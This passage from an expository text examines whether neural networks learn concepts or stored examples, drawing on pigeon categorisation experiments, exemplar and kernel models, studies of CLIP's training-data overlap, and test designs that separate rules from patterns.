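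In another of these experiments, pigeons scored 81% on old pictures and 64% on new ones. The drop suggests that they had memorised individual pictures, but equal scores wouldn't show that they had learned something more abstract. In *Digital embryos*, eight pigeons classified familiar computer-generated shapes correctly 91.8% of the time and new ones 91.4% of the time. The exemplar formula can also produce this result if the new shapes lie among the old ones.

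### Same and different

Learning a relation such as *same* is harder to explain by similarity to stored pictures. Two identical shoes and two identical trees are both instances of *same*, although a shoe looks nothing like a tree. Katz and Wright tested whether pigeons could learn this relation. A pigeon saw one picture above another and had to peck the lower picture if the two were the same, or a white rectangle if they were different. Katz and Wright started with eight pictures, gradually increased the number to 1,024, and tested the birds on new pictures along the way.

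The animals did better on new pictures as the training set grew. Pigeons did as well on new pictures as on the training pictures once the set reached 256 pictures, and monkeys did so at 128 on a similar task. After training on a small set, an animal may know only how to respond to particular pictures or pairs. A researcher who tested pigeons only after such training would have wrongly concluded that they cannot learn the relation.

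Katz and Wright also asked people to rate how similar the new pictures were to the training pictures. The ratings had little or no correlation with the animals' success, which is evidence against the idea that the animals relied on resemblance to the training pictures. But people may not judge similarity as pigeons do, and a larger training set makes it more likely that part of a new picture will match part of a familiar one. The procedure also allowed a simpler strategy. Because the upper picture appeared first, a pigeon could peck the lower picture whenever it looked like something the bird had just seen. This would work for any new picture and would require remembering the last few seconds, but not comparing the two pictures as a pair.

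### Transfer to a new region without a rule

Some experiments try to detect a rule by using test items that are very different from the training items. In *Testing analogical rule transfer in pigeons (Columba livia)*, Qadri, Ashby and colleagues used discs with stripes that varied in width and tilt. In the rule-based task, only one of these features mattered. For example, discs with steeper stripes belonged to one category whatever the width of the stripes. In the other task, called information integration, the correct category depended on width and tilt together. The pigeons trained on discs from one part of the range of widths and tilts, then saw discs from another part.

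In earlier experiments, people who had learned the rule-based task continued to answer almost perfectly in the new region, while those who had learned the other task had to start again. The researchers inferred that the first group had used an explicit rule and the second had learned to associate responses with particular kinds of disc.

Pigeons showed a similar contrast. In the new region, the three that learned the rule-based task were right 64%, 64% and 81% of the time, and the four that learned the other task were right between 32% and 47% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The reasoning applied to people would imply that the first three pigeons had a rule. But the two groups had learned at about the same speed, whereas people learn the rule-based task faster.

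Qadri and colleagues therefore fitted several mathematical models to the pigeons' answers. For five of the seven pigeons, the best fit was a model that uses no rule and only learns associations between responses and values of width and tilt. Qadri and colleagues conclude that researchers need to reconsider whether this kind of transfer is evidence for a rule.

The exemplar formula shows why transfer can occur without a concept. In a simplified case, each training category has one stored example at its centre, on the experiment's scales from 0 to 100. In a rule-based task, A is at (36.3, 22.5) and B is at (63.7, 22.5), so only the first number matters. A test disc at (36.3, 77.5) is at distance 55 from A and 82.4 from B. Moving the disc from the training region to this new region adds 55 to both distances. Because the formula divides one sum of similarities by another, the added distance cancels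 out, and the formula gives A the same probability as it did in the training region.

In the information-integration task, the stored example of category A is at (20.9, 40.3) and that of B is at (40.3, 20.9). The centre of category A in the new region, at (59.7, 79.2), is 77.7 from both, so the formula predicts chance performance there. It therefore predicts success after rule-based training and failure after information-integration training, as a theory of explicit rules does. It doesn't explain why one pigeon scored well below chance.

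The same cancellation could explain the dog neuron's response to sketches. If the lack of colour makes a sketch equally unlike photographs of dogs, cats and chairs, it doesn't change which category is closest.

### Changing what some members mean

Herrnstein later proposed a stricter test for concepts. In *Levels of Stimulus Control* (1990), he ranked five abilities:

1. Discrimination, or telling one stimulus from another.
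2. Categorisation by rote, or memorising which items belong together.
3. Open-ended categorisation, or extending a category to new items that resemble its members.
4. Concepts, where something learned about a few members spreads to the others further than their similarity can explain.
5. Abstract relations, such as *same* or *inside*.

By this ranking, the pigeons that recognised new photographs of trees showed an open-ended category, although the 1976 paper called it a natural concept. The dog neuron's success with sketches would rank at the same level.

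*Formation of Equivalence Sets in Pigeons* (Vaughan, 1988) shows what the fourth level requires. Vaughan divided 40 slides of trees arbitrarily into two sets and gave pigeons food for pecking at slides from only one set. Once the pigeons had learned this, Vaughan repeatedly reversed the rewards. At first, the pigeons had to relearn the slides each time. After many reversals, they needed to see only a few slides under the new arrangement before they changed their responses to the rest.

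Visual similarity cannot explain this, because the slides in each set looked no more like one another than like the slides in the other set. The pigeons must have learned in some way that the members of a set belonged together. *Mechanisms of object recognition* describes a related effect with real categories. When pigeons had learned to give the same response to two categories that looked different, as cars and flowers might, new learning about one category transferred to the other.

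Vaughan's result also bears on whether generalisation is necessary for having a concept. The sets were arbitrary, so there was no correct answer for a new slide, and the pigeons could meet Herrnstein's standard without generalising to any new picture. An exemplar theorist could reply that memories include their context. After enough reversals, a pigeon might have stored each slide together with which other slides were bringing food at the time. Getting food for those slides would then cue the right set of memories. This explanation requires more than visual similarity, but not necessarily a single internal state for each set.

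One could adapt the test to the dog network by retraining it to give a new label to photographs of Labradors, then checking which other images received that label. If the label spread to other dogs, that would be only weak evidence of a concept, since other dogs resemble Labradors. It would be stronger evidence if the label spread to sketches of dogs but not to photographs of wolves, which look more like the Labrador photographs than the sketches do in most respects.

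The highest level is difficult for pigeons even with special training. In *Teaching pigeons an abstract relational rule*, Herrnstein, Vaughan and colleagues (1989) showed four pigeons pictures of a closed curve and a dot. They rewarded two of the pigeons for pecking when the dot was inside the curve and the other two for pecking when it was outside. After 49 sessions, the pigeons had learned almost nothing. The researchers then coloured the inside of the curve bright red, later dark red, and finally black like the background. With this help the pigeons learned the task. With new curves, 68% to 80% of their pecks were at the correct kind of picture, compared with over 90% for the training pictures. When a picture had one dot inside and one outside, all four pecked much as they did at rewarded pictures. They seem to have looked for a dot in the rewarded place and ignored the other one.

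### Trained networks as sums over examples

The exemplar model may be relevant to neural networks even though they don't usually keep a list of their training photographs. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos argued for a connection in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020). A kernel machine is a program that predicts by comparing a new item with its training examples and adding up the results, each multiplied by a weight.

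The argument follows the effect of training on a single new input, such as a sketch. At each step of gradient descent, every training photograph shifts the network's weights a little, which also changes the output for the sketch. The change is large if the output for the sketch depends on the same weights as the output for the photograph, and zero if the two depend on different weights. Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives:

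output for x ≈ output before training + sum over training examples i of aᵢ × K(x, xᵢ)

K(x, xᵢ) measures how much the outputs for x and for training example xᵢ depended on the same weights during training, and aᵢ reflects the network's error on example i over the same period. The approximation becomes exact as the training steps become infinitely small. Domingos concluded that deep networks in effect memorise their training data and predict using a similarity function.

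Domingos's formula resembles Nosofsky's, but its measure of similarity, K, depends on what the network has learned, whereas the psychologist in the dot experiments chose a measure of distance and applied it to every item. If training has made the network insensitive to colour and sensitive to the arrangement of body parts, two images with the same arrangement will have a high K even if they look very different. K itself may then contain whatever the network has learned about dogs. The aᵢ also depend on the new input x, unlike the weights in an ordinary kernel machine.

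K can be very different from ordinary resemblance, as in a model that multiplies its input by one adjustable weight w, which starts at zero. The model trains on a single example, in which the input 1 should give the output 2, so w becomes 2. It then correctly gives 200 for an input of 100. In Domingos's formula, this answer is a₁ × K, where a₁ is 2 and K is 100 × 1. The input 100 therefore counts as a hundred times as "similar" to the training example as the example is to itself. The model has learned to double numbers, even though its answer can also be described as a comparison with a stored example.

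The argument therefore cannot show whether a network has learned a concept or stored a collection of examples. It applies to any smooth model trained by gradient descent, including one that has learned exactly the right rule. It would apply to a network before and after "grokking", a delayed change from memorised answers to a general method.

A researcher can test the exemplar explanation only by choosing a similarity measure that doesn't come from the network under test. For the dog neuron, the measure could be how much the outlines of a sketch and a photograph overlap. If the neuron fires only for the sketches that most resemble training photographs of dogs by this measure, stored examples are a plausible explanation. If it also fires for dog sketches that are closer to photographs of other animals, outline overlap doesn't explain its success. Another measure still might, but one flexible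 enough to fit every success would have the same weakness as K.

### Stored examples in human concepts

The objection assumes that stored examples are a poor substitute for a concept. The two would clearly differ if people's concepts were definitions, as early psychological theories proposed. But *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks* recounts that research by Eleanor Rosch and others in the 1970s found that natural categories had no defining features and that their members instead resembled each other in overlapping ways. Prototype and exemplar models were both developed to explain how people use such categories.

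People may also differ in which method they use. *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events* reports an experiment in which 71 people first learned to associate particular animals with particular scenes, which the researchers expected to encourage reliance on individual memories. When the participants later classified new animals, a prototype model best fitted the responses of about 58% of them, and an exemplar model best fitted those of 20%. Neither model fitted most of the rest better than chance. Few people would say that the 58% had a concept of the categories and the 20% did not.

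In Hintzman's simulation, stored examples produce a general idea when something prompts the memory, so there is no need to choose between explaining a concept by examples and explaining it by a general idea. Hintzman suggests this could explain why the meaning of a word like "eat" varies with context, since a termite eating and a princess eating would activate different memories. If human concepts work even partly like this, finding that a network relies on stored examples would not show that it lacks a concept in the human sense.

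People can also correct their judgements of similarity using what they are told. Hintzman notes that we learn some categories from definitions, such as *prime number*, and some exceptions from being told, such as that a bat is not a bird. A child told this can stop calling bats birds without seeing a new example. The dog network learns only from labelled photographs, so it can't correct itself this way, even if it succeeds on sketches.

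## Finding out what the training data contained

The dog example assumes that the network trained only on photographs, so the sketches are new to it. Real networks often train on hundreds of millions of images that a program collected from the web, and nobody has looked through them all. If those images include drawings of dogs, a pattern collection could have acquired a separate detector for drawn dogs, and firing for a new sketch would be very weak evidence of a concept. Anyone who claims that a network generalises beyond its training data therefore has to show what the data contained.

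### Kinds of novelty

The same sketch of a dog can be new in different ways, depending on what the network saw during training.

| Status of the sketch | What the training data contained | What success rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate | The same sketch, perhaps cropped or shifted | Nothing, since the network may have memorised it |
| New item | Other sketches of dogs | Memory of that particular image |
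| New combination | Photographs of dogs, and sketches of other things | Detectors or stored examples for drawn dogs |
| New style | Photographs of dogs, but no sketches of anything | Anything learned from sketches |
| New category | Photographs and sketches of other things, but no dogs | Anything learned from pictures of dogs |

A network trained without a label for dogs can't answer "dog", so a test on a new category has to measure something else, such as whether the network responds similarly to different dogs. Even if the style or category is new, the outline of a sketch could still resemble something in the stored photographs.

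Whether test images are out-of-distribution depends on what the network was trained on, though researchers often use the term as if it described the images alone. ImageNet-Sketch, for example, contains about 51,000 sketches of the same 1,000 categories as ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million labelled images, mostly photographs. The sketches are a new style for a network trained on ImageNet, but a network trained on images from the web may already have seen near-duplicates of them.

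### Why the convex hull is a poor boundary

A tempting way to avoid these distinctions is to define novelty by geometry. Each image is a list of numbers, and so a point in a space with one dimension per number. The convex hull of the training images contains every point x that is a weighted average of them:

x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1

With one measurement, such as a dog's height, the convex hull of the training data is the range from the smallest value to the largest. With two, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. By this definition, a network interpolates when a new example lies inside the hull and extrapolates when it lies outside.

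The definition stops being useful in high dimensions. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points drawn uniformly at random from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point becomes almost certain to lie outside the convex hull of the earlier ones unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. This threshold is about 51 points for 20 dimensions and 11 trillion for 100. An ImageNet picture, in the format that Balestriero and colleagues used, has 150,528 dimensions.

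Pictures are not scattered evenly and may vary in only a few ways, but this doesn't help if the variation is curved. When Balestriero and colleagues simulated points along a single bent line, the number of examples needed still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the line bent through.

They also looked at the features that a trained network computes from ImageNet pictures. With 10 of the 512 features, chosen at random, about 90% of ordinary held-out images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 20 features the share fell to 26%, and with 30 it fell to 1%. By this definition, a network extrapolates when it recognises a new photograph of a Labrador, just as it does when it recognises a pencil sketch. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that in high dimensions most of a shape's volume lies near its boundary.

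The definition also fails in the other direction. Averaging two training photographs pixel by pixel, one of a dog and one of a car, gives a double exposure that lies inside the hull, though it may look like nothing in the training data.

How far an image lies from the training data may be more informative than whether it lies inside or outside the hull of that data. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that test images fall outside the hull but calls the extent of the extrapolation "significant yet limited". Measuring distance requires choosing what counts as similar, and the most thorough work on this question has been on a model called CLIP.

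### Near-copies in CLIP's training data

CLIP, the 2021 OpenAI model in which researchers found the "Spider-Man neuron", learns to match images from the web with their captions. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with captions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and chooses the best match. CLIP did far better on sketches and paintings than networks trained on ImageNet, and many researchers took this as a sign that it generalised to new kinds of image.

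Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, checked whether the sketches were new to it. They worked with LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images that others had used to train an open version of CLIP. To compare two images, they had an existing CLIP model turn each into a list of numbers and took the cosine of the angle between the lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. The nearest-neighbour similarity of a test image t is its similarity to the closest training image:

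s(t) = the largest value of cos(t, x) over all training images x

By a strict threshold on this measure, 1,553 of the 50,889 sketches in ImageNet-Sketch (3.1%) had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, while only 18 (0.04%) had near-duplicates in ImageNet. CLIP's accuracy also rose with similarity, from about 35% on sketches whose nearest neighbour had a similarity of 0.38 to as much as 69% when the training data contained a near-copy.

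This correlation doesn't prove that the similar images caused the success. A typical drawing of a dog is probably easier to recognise than an odd one, and the web probably contains more drawings like it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore changed the training data and trained CLIP again:

1. They removed repeated images from LAION-400M, which left about 200 million, and added the ImageNet training images.
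2. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet.
3. They deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that.
4. They trained a new CLIP model from scratch on what remained.

The remaining data were no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet was. The researchers did the same for other test sets, including ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions. The table gives the percentage of images that each new model classified correctly.

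| Training data | Images deleted | ImageNet validation images | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M plus ImageNet | None | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Without close matches to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Without close matches to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Without close matches to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

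Deleting the close matches to ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on the sketches by 5.4 percentage points. If the usual relation between the two scores held, a network trained only on ImageNet that matched CLIP on the validation images would classify about 14% of the sketches correctly. The close matches therefore account for about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point lead. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that high similarity to the test images was not the main reason for CLIP's success.

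One weakness is that the researchers measured similarity with another CLIP model, which was trained in the same way as the network under test and may miss the same similarities. When they repeated the measurement with a larger model, the two sets of similarities had correlations of 0.80 to 0.93, depending on the test set. This is only partly reassuring, because the larger model was also a CLIP model.

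### Removing drawings altogether

Deleting close matches still leaves many drawings in the training data. This is a case of domain contamination, in which the data contain the kind of example that the test assumes to be new, even if they contain no copy of any test item. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) tried to remove all examples of that kind.

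The researchers first needed a rule for what counts as a drawing. They called an image natural if it preserved fine texture, as photographs do, and a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, as in sketches, paintings and clip art. They put borderline cases, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible hand, in a third group. One of them labelled 19,000 images from LAION-200M by this rule. When two others relabelled 3,000 of these, the majority label matched the original 93% of the time.

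The researchers then trained classifiers on the labels and applied them to the whole collection. They set the thresholds strictly enough that 98% of the images selected from a validation sample were of the right kind. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million natural images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions. The strict thresholds left most of the 200 million images in neither set.

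The test sets also needed cleaning. The researchers inspected 1,000 images from a test set of paintings and found that 101 were natural images. A network can classify those correctly even if it cannot classify paintings.

The next table shows the average percentage of correct answers on the cleaned test sets for CLIP models each trained on 57 million images.

| Training data | Natural test images | Rendition test images |
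|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0 | 39.6 |

CLIP trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as CLIP trained on the random sample. The ratio of the two accuracies was around 0.4 on most of the rendition test sets, and it changed little as the researchers varied the training data from 4 million to 57 million images. The model trained on LAION-Natural scored 22.0% on the original test sets and 17.8% on the cleaned ones, so stray photographs in the original sets had inflated its measured accuracy on renditions.

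Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control which objects appeared in LAION-Natural, so some of the drop could have come from losing pictures of certain objects rather than from losing a style. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because the model did slightly better on natural test images than the one trained on a random sample. Any renditions the classifier missed would have made the measured drop too small.

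### Why the two results are compatible

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2023 that CLIP did not need training images similar to the test sketches, and in 2024 that it depended heavily on drawings in its training data. The two findings are compatible if deleting the similar images left other drawings in the data.

The 2023 procedure deleted a drawing only if it was closer to some test image than anything in ImageNet was. It kept a drawing of a teapot that resembled no test sketch, and a drawing of a dog in an unusual pose or technique. Mayilvahanan and colleagues applied their new classifiers to the data left after deleting close matches to all six test sets, and found at least 11 million renditions, compared with at least 16 million before the deletion. Roughly three quarters of the renditions had survived, by either the strict or the default setting of the classifiers.

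The network could learn from the remaining drawings how lines and flat colours represent solid objects. It could learn what dogs look like from photographs and the remaining drawings of dogs. It could therefore recognise a test sketch without having been trained on anything very close to it. When the training data contains no drawings at all, the network has to infer how drawings relate to photographs, which it does much less well.

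The 2023 experiment shows that CLIP can handle new items that have no close match in its training data. It doesn't quite show success with new combinations, because some sketches of dogs remained in the training data. The 2023 paper leaves open whether CLIP could learn to recognise sketches of dogs from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs. Testing this would require deleting every sketch of a dog while keeping sketches of other animals.

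The 2024 experiment tested models on a new style, and they partly succeeded. Their 17.8% accuracy on the rendition test sets is real generalisation from natural images, because guessing would give less than 1%. Models that had seen more natural images also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. Networks evidently learn something from photographs that carries over to drawings, but the accuracy figures can't show how much of this is a concept of a dog and how much is shared outlines. Neither experiment examined individual neurons or whether drawings and photographs pass through the same circuits.

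Finding no copies of the test sketches in CLIP's training data would not be enough to show that the dog neuron generalises beyond that data, because CLIP had millions of other drawings to learn from.

### Searching and tracing text

The same problem arises with language models, but kinds of text are harder to separate from each other than photographs are from drawings. Developers of the largest models also seldom publish their training data, so outsiders often can't check directly what it contained.

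Where the data are public, the simplest check is to search them for the test question, usually by looking for long runs of identical words. A match proves that the model could have memorised the item. Finding no match is much weaker evidence that it could not have, because the search will miss a paraphrase, a translation or the same puzzle with different names. Even a new item may closely resemble the training data. If a model correctly adds 4,817 and 2,968, a search may find that this sum never appears in the data, but it does not detect domain contamination from thousands of other four-digit sums.

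A more ambitious approach is to ask which training documents influenced an answer. The most direct way to find out is to delete a document, train the model again and see whether the answer changes. This is what the CLIP experiments did with millions of images at once, and each training run took several days on a machine with four or eight specialised chips. Repeating it for every document behind a large language model is out of the question, so researchers estimate the effect. A standard estimate, the influence function, is:

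change in error on the answer if document z is deleted ≈ (1/N) × g(answer) · H⁻¹ g(z)

N is the number of training documents. g(z) is the gradient for document z, meaning how the error on that document would change with a slight change in each weight, and g(answer) is the same for the answer. H⁻¹ corrects for the overall training error being more sensitive to some combinations of weights than to others. The estimate is large and positive when learning from the document moved the weights in a direction that also reduced the error on the answer.

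In the addition example, if the most influential documents contained the sum itself, the model probably remembered it. If they worked through other sums, that would suggest the model had learned a procedure, or at least parts of one. The estimate of influence is rough for large networks, and it can miss cases where thousands of documents each had a tiny effect. The caution about Domingos's formula also applies, because even a model that has learned exactly the right rule learned it from documents, and the method will find some of them.

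### Tests with a date, and data made to order

Researchers who can't inspect the training data can test a model on material that didn't exist when the developer collected the data. Owen and Bye (2026) describe such a test, run by the research group Epoch AI, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Models had to invent a way of training AI systems that worked as well as a technique from a recent paper they had never seen. The technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has an AI system teach itself from its earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

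Epoch AI also tested two newer models, which did better but still did not fully solve the task. These models already knew of the technique, so their higher scores can't show that they were better at inventing things. For them, the task was partly to recall and rebuild a published method. The task had lost its value as a test of invention within months. A method's publication date rules out recall only for models whose training data are older, and developers may add newer material to a model after its main training.

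A recent date also doesn't guarantee a new kind of problem. An exam written last week may consist of old questions with new numbers, and a language model that has seen the old questions has already seen those kinds of problem.

The most reliable way to know what a network was trained on is to generate all of its training data. A researcher could write a program that produces sums, train a small language model on nothing else, and leave out every sum in which a 7 appears in the hundreds column. If the model then solved such sums, it would be handling a combination that was certainly absent from its training data. Lovering and Pavlick's images of made-up classes, discussed earlier, gave them this kind of control, but only over the two networks trained from scratch. However, a small network trained on artificial data may learn differently from a large one trained on the web.

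### A proof that nobody had written

A correct solution to an open problem is the extreme case of a dated test, because the answer did not exist when training ended. *3SUM* is a well-known computer science problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. Decades of work had brought only slight improvements that left the exponent at 2, and researchers had adopted the hypothesis that no method could lower it. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the hypothesis with a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the central algorithm, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened. Claude also verified the main results with Lean, a program that checks proofs.

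Claude can't have retrieved this result, because no copy of it existed. A model that only repeated the prevailing view in its training data would have answered that such a method probably didn't exist.

But most of the parts were in the literature. The algorithm concerns matrices, which are tables of numbers, and builds on three older steps:

- In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and how to apply the trick repeatedly to larger matrices.
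- In 1981, Arnold Schönhage published an identity that computes two small matrix products at once.
- In 1982, Don Coppersmith used that identity to multiply long, thin matrices quickly.

Unlike Coppersmith's method, which computes every entry of the product, the new algorithm computes only the requested entries and skips the branches of the calculation that don't contribute to them. This saves work because Schönhage's identity lets many entries share the same intermediate results. In the simplified version in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026), each entry is the sum of six shared products minus one product of its own. Other researchers had already shown how to turn 3SUM into a problem of this kind to argue that the matrix problem must be hard, but the same conversion turns a fast method for the matrix problem into a fast method for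 3SUM.

Karingula and Lovett say the central new idea is to exploit the fact that only some entries are needed. This idea was not entirely new to experts, since Alman and Vassilevska Williams mention that they had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. In the terms used above, the proof combines known techniques in a new way and includes one step that specialists had tried and failed to make.

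The reuse doesn't show that Claude lacks the concept of a matrix, since mathematicians who have the concept also build on earlier work. The proof is strong evidence that Claude does more than retrieve stored answers or apply patterns that work only on problems close to solved ones. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that Claude tries a great many combinations of known techniques and keeps whatever passes a check. Judging that possibility would require knowing how many attempts failed and how Claude chose what to try. The proof is evidence about the whole system, and doesn't show which neuron or feature represents a concept.

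### A checklist

Before accepting that a network succeeded beyond its training data, a reader can check the following:

1. Which kind of novelty does the claim need: a new item, combination, style or category?
2. Did the researchers have the training data? If not, the novelty is an assumption unless dates or some other evidence support it.
3. Did they search for near-duplicates as well as exact copies, using a measure of similarity that doesn't come from the network under test?
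4. Did they look for the whole kind of example, such as drawings of anything, and inspect a sample by eye?
5. Does the test set itself contain only the kind of example it is supposed to contain?
6. If they retrained the network without that kind of example, did they compare it with one trained on equally many examples?
7. If the claim relies on dates, does the test material postdate all the training of every model tested?
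8. If the network produced a new result, which of its parts were already published?

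## Designing a test on which the rival explanations disagree

A test is informative only if the concept reading and the pattern reading predict different results. Sketches may therefore be a poor test, even if the training data contained none, because the dog neuron might fire for them on either reading.

Suppose a researcher gives the two readings even odds. On an easy test, the neuron would pass with probability 0.90 if it has the concept and 0.88 if it is a pattern collection. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the probability of the concept reading only to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.88), or about 51%. On a harder test, the probabilities of passing are 0.80 and 0.10, so a pass raises the probability of the concept reading to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.10), or about 89%. The harder test is more useful even though a neuron with the concept is more likely to fail it. A failure on the harder test is also more informative,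 since it lowers the probability of the concept reading to about 18%, compared with 45% for a failure on the easy test.

Repeating the easy test hardly helps. Ten passes in a row would raise the probability from 50% to only 56%, even if the results were independent. Results on ten sketches by one artist may not be, because the sketches are likely to share the same quirks.

Researchers can estimate how often a system that has learned only a collection of patterns would pass a test by building such a system and testing it. Odouard and Mitchell (2022), in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, describe a test that this method showed to be flawed. In each RAVEN puzzle, the solver picks one of eight pictures to complete a three-by-three grid. Networks that saw only the eight pictures chose correctly over 90% of the time, while people who saw the whole puzzle averaged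 84%. The program that generated the puzzles made each wrong answer by altering the right one, so the right answer was the one with the most common shape, size and colour. Later versions of RAVEN changed how the wrong answers were made.

### Shape against texture

A photograph of a cat contains both the shape of a cat and the texture of its fur, so a correct label doesn't show which one a network used. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues separated the two with a cue-conflict test. They used software that repaints one picture in the style of another to make images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. A network that labels this image "cat" has used the shape, and one that labels it "elephant" has used the texture.

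Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, describe the test in detail. It has 1,280 images from 16 categories, and its score is:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that people score about 95% for shape. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly followed texture, which suggested that they recognised cats by their fur rather than their shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that networks trained to generate images favour shape much more, and that the results vary greatly from one object to another.

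The shape-bias score has several faults. Kim and colleagues point out that a network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that does so in 80% and 20%. Many of the images are also hard to recognise, such as a keyboard with elephant texture that no longer looks like a keyboard. When networks trained on ImageNet could choose from all their labels, they named the shape only 4% of the time and the texture 21%. *Visual Anagrams* found that removing the texture from the background raised networks' shape bias, although the shape had not changed.

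Kim and colleagues built a replacement test with 6,000 images in 20 categories that people recognise easily. It shows shape and texture in separate images and measures how high the network ranks the correct label. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, had a texture preference of 0.77 on the original test but only 0.49, almost no preference, on the new one. Two families of larger networks, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, consistently preferred shape. However, the new test doesn't put the cues in conflict, so it measures which cues a network can use, not which one it follows when they disagree.

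Training also affects whether networks rely more on texture or shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) still found a texture bias in standard image networks on a small cue-conflict set, but networks whose training also used language shifted markedly towards shape.

The same method can test the newest models on harder judgements. One object can appear above another in a picture because it is farther away rather than higher up. *CueClash* (2026) reports that leading vision-language models give answers about the positions of objects in three dimensions that stay close to the layout of the flat picture.

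For the dog neuron, a cue-conflict test could rule out a detector for fur, but not a collection of detectors for ears, muzzles and backs, because those are shapes too. Ruling those out would take images in which the parts and the whole disagree, such as a teapot with a dog's ears and muzzle attached, or a dog whose pose hides its ears and muzzle.

### The same statistics without the rule

Another way to separate a rule from the patterns it produces is to make a second set of examples that has the patterns but not the rule. Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, did this with a game. The player sees a seven-by-seven board of covered tiles with one red tile showing. Clicking a tile reveals whether it is red or blue, and the player tries to uncover all the red tiles and as few blue ones as possible.

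On some boards, the red tiles followed one of eight rules, such as forming a rectangle, a symmetrical pattern or two copies of one shape. A player who grasps the rule can work out where the remaining red tiles must be.

Kumar and colleagues then made matching boards without the rule:

1. For each rule, they trained a network to predict the colour of a hidden tile from the other 48.
2. They started with a random board, hid one tile and recoloured it according to the network's prediction.
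3. They did this for every tile on the board, and went through the whole board 20 times.

The resulting boards had nearly the same proportion of red tiles as the originals, and pairs and chains of three neighbouring tiles matched in colour about as often. The boards differed slightly from the originals on these measures for two of the rules, pyramid and symmetry.

The researchers tested 800 people, each on boards of a single type, and trained separate networks for each type. People did better on the boards with rules, while all four network designs did better on the boards without them. One of the four was a transformer, the design behind today's language models. In one symmetrical position, the main network chose a tile that had to be blue if the board was symmetrical, while most people chose one that had to be red.

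There were exceptions. People did about equally well on symmetrical boards and their matches, and the main network did better with the rule than without it for rectangles and crosses. On the boards without rules, the networks' overall advantage over people was not statistically significant.

The experiment is good evidence that people and these networks played differently, but it doesn't sharply separate rules from statistics. Symmetry is a statistical regularity involving many tiles at once. If the matching boards had reproduced every regularity of the originals, they would have been symmetrical too. A matched control can therefore exclude only the patterns it matches. A neural network also generated the control boards, which may have made them easier for other neural networks to learn. And the networks were small and trained only on this game, so their results are weak evidence about current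 models.

A similar control for the dog neuron would be to rearrange the pencil strokes of each dog sketch until people no longer saw a dog, while keeping the strokes' number, length and curvature the same. If the neuron fired as strongly for the rearranged strokes as for the original sketches, its response to the originals would not be evidence of a concept.

### New words, same grammar

If two tasks share an abstract structure and nothing else, learning one should help with the other only if the learner has picked up that structure. An, Lin and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to grammar in *Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?* Their networks translated English-like sentences into a formal notation, turning a subject followed by a verb into a predicate followed by its agent in brackets.

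The experiment used three tasks but tested performance only on Task B. Task B's training examples had clauses nested at most two deep, but its test sentences could nest them up to 12 deep or put modifying phrases in new positions. Task A used the same grammar as B with different words. Task C used the same words as A but reversed the order of the output, so its grammar was of little use for B.

The table shows the percentage of test sentences in task B that each network translated exactly. T5 and GPT-2 are early language models that had already learned from large amounts of ordinary text.

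| Network | Trained on B only | Trained on A, then B | Trained on C, then B |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 18.7 | 71.9 | 16.0 |
| GPT-2 | 8.0 | 47.9 | 8.1 |
| T5 without earlier training on text | 4.7 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| GPT-2 without earlier training on text | 5.1 | 6.8 | 4.7 |

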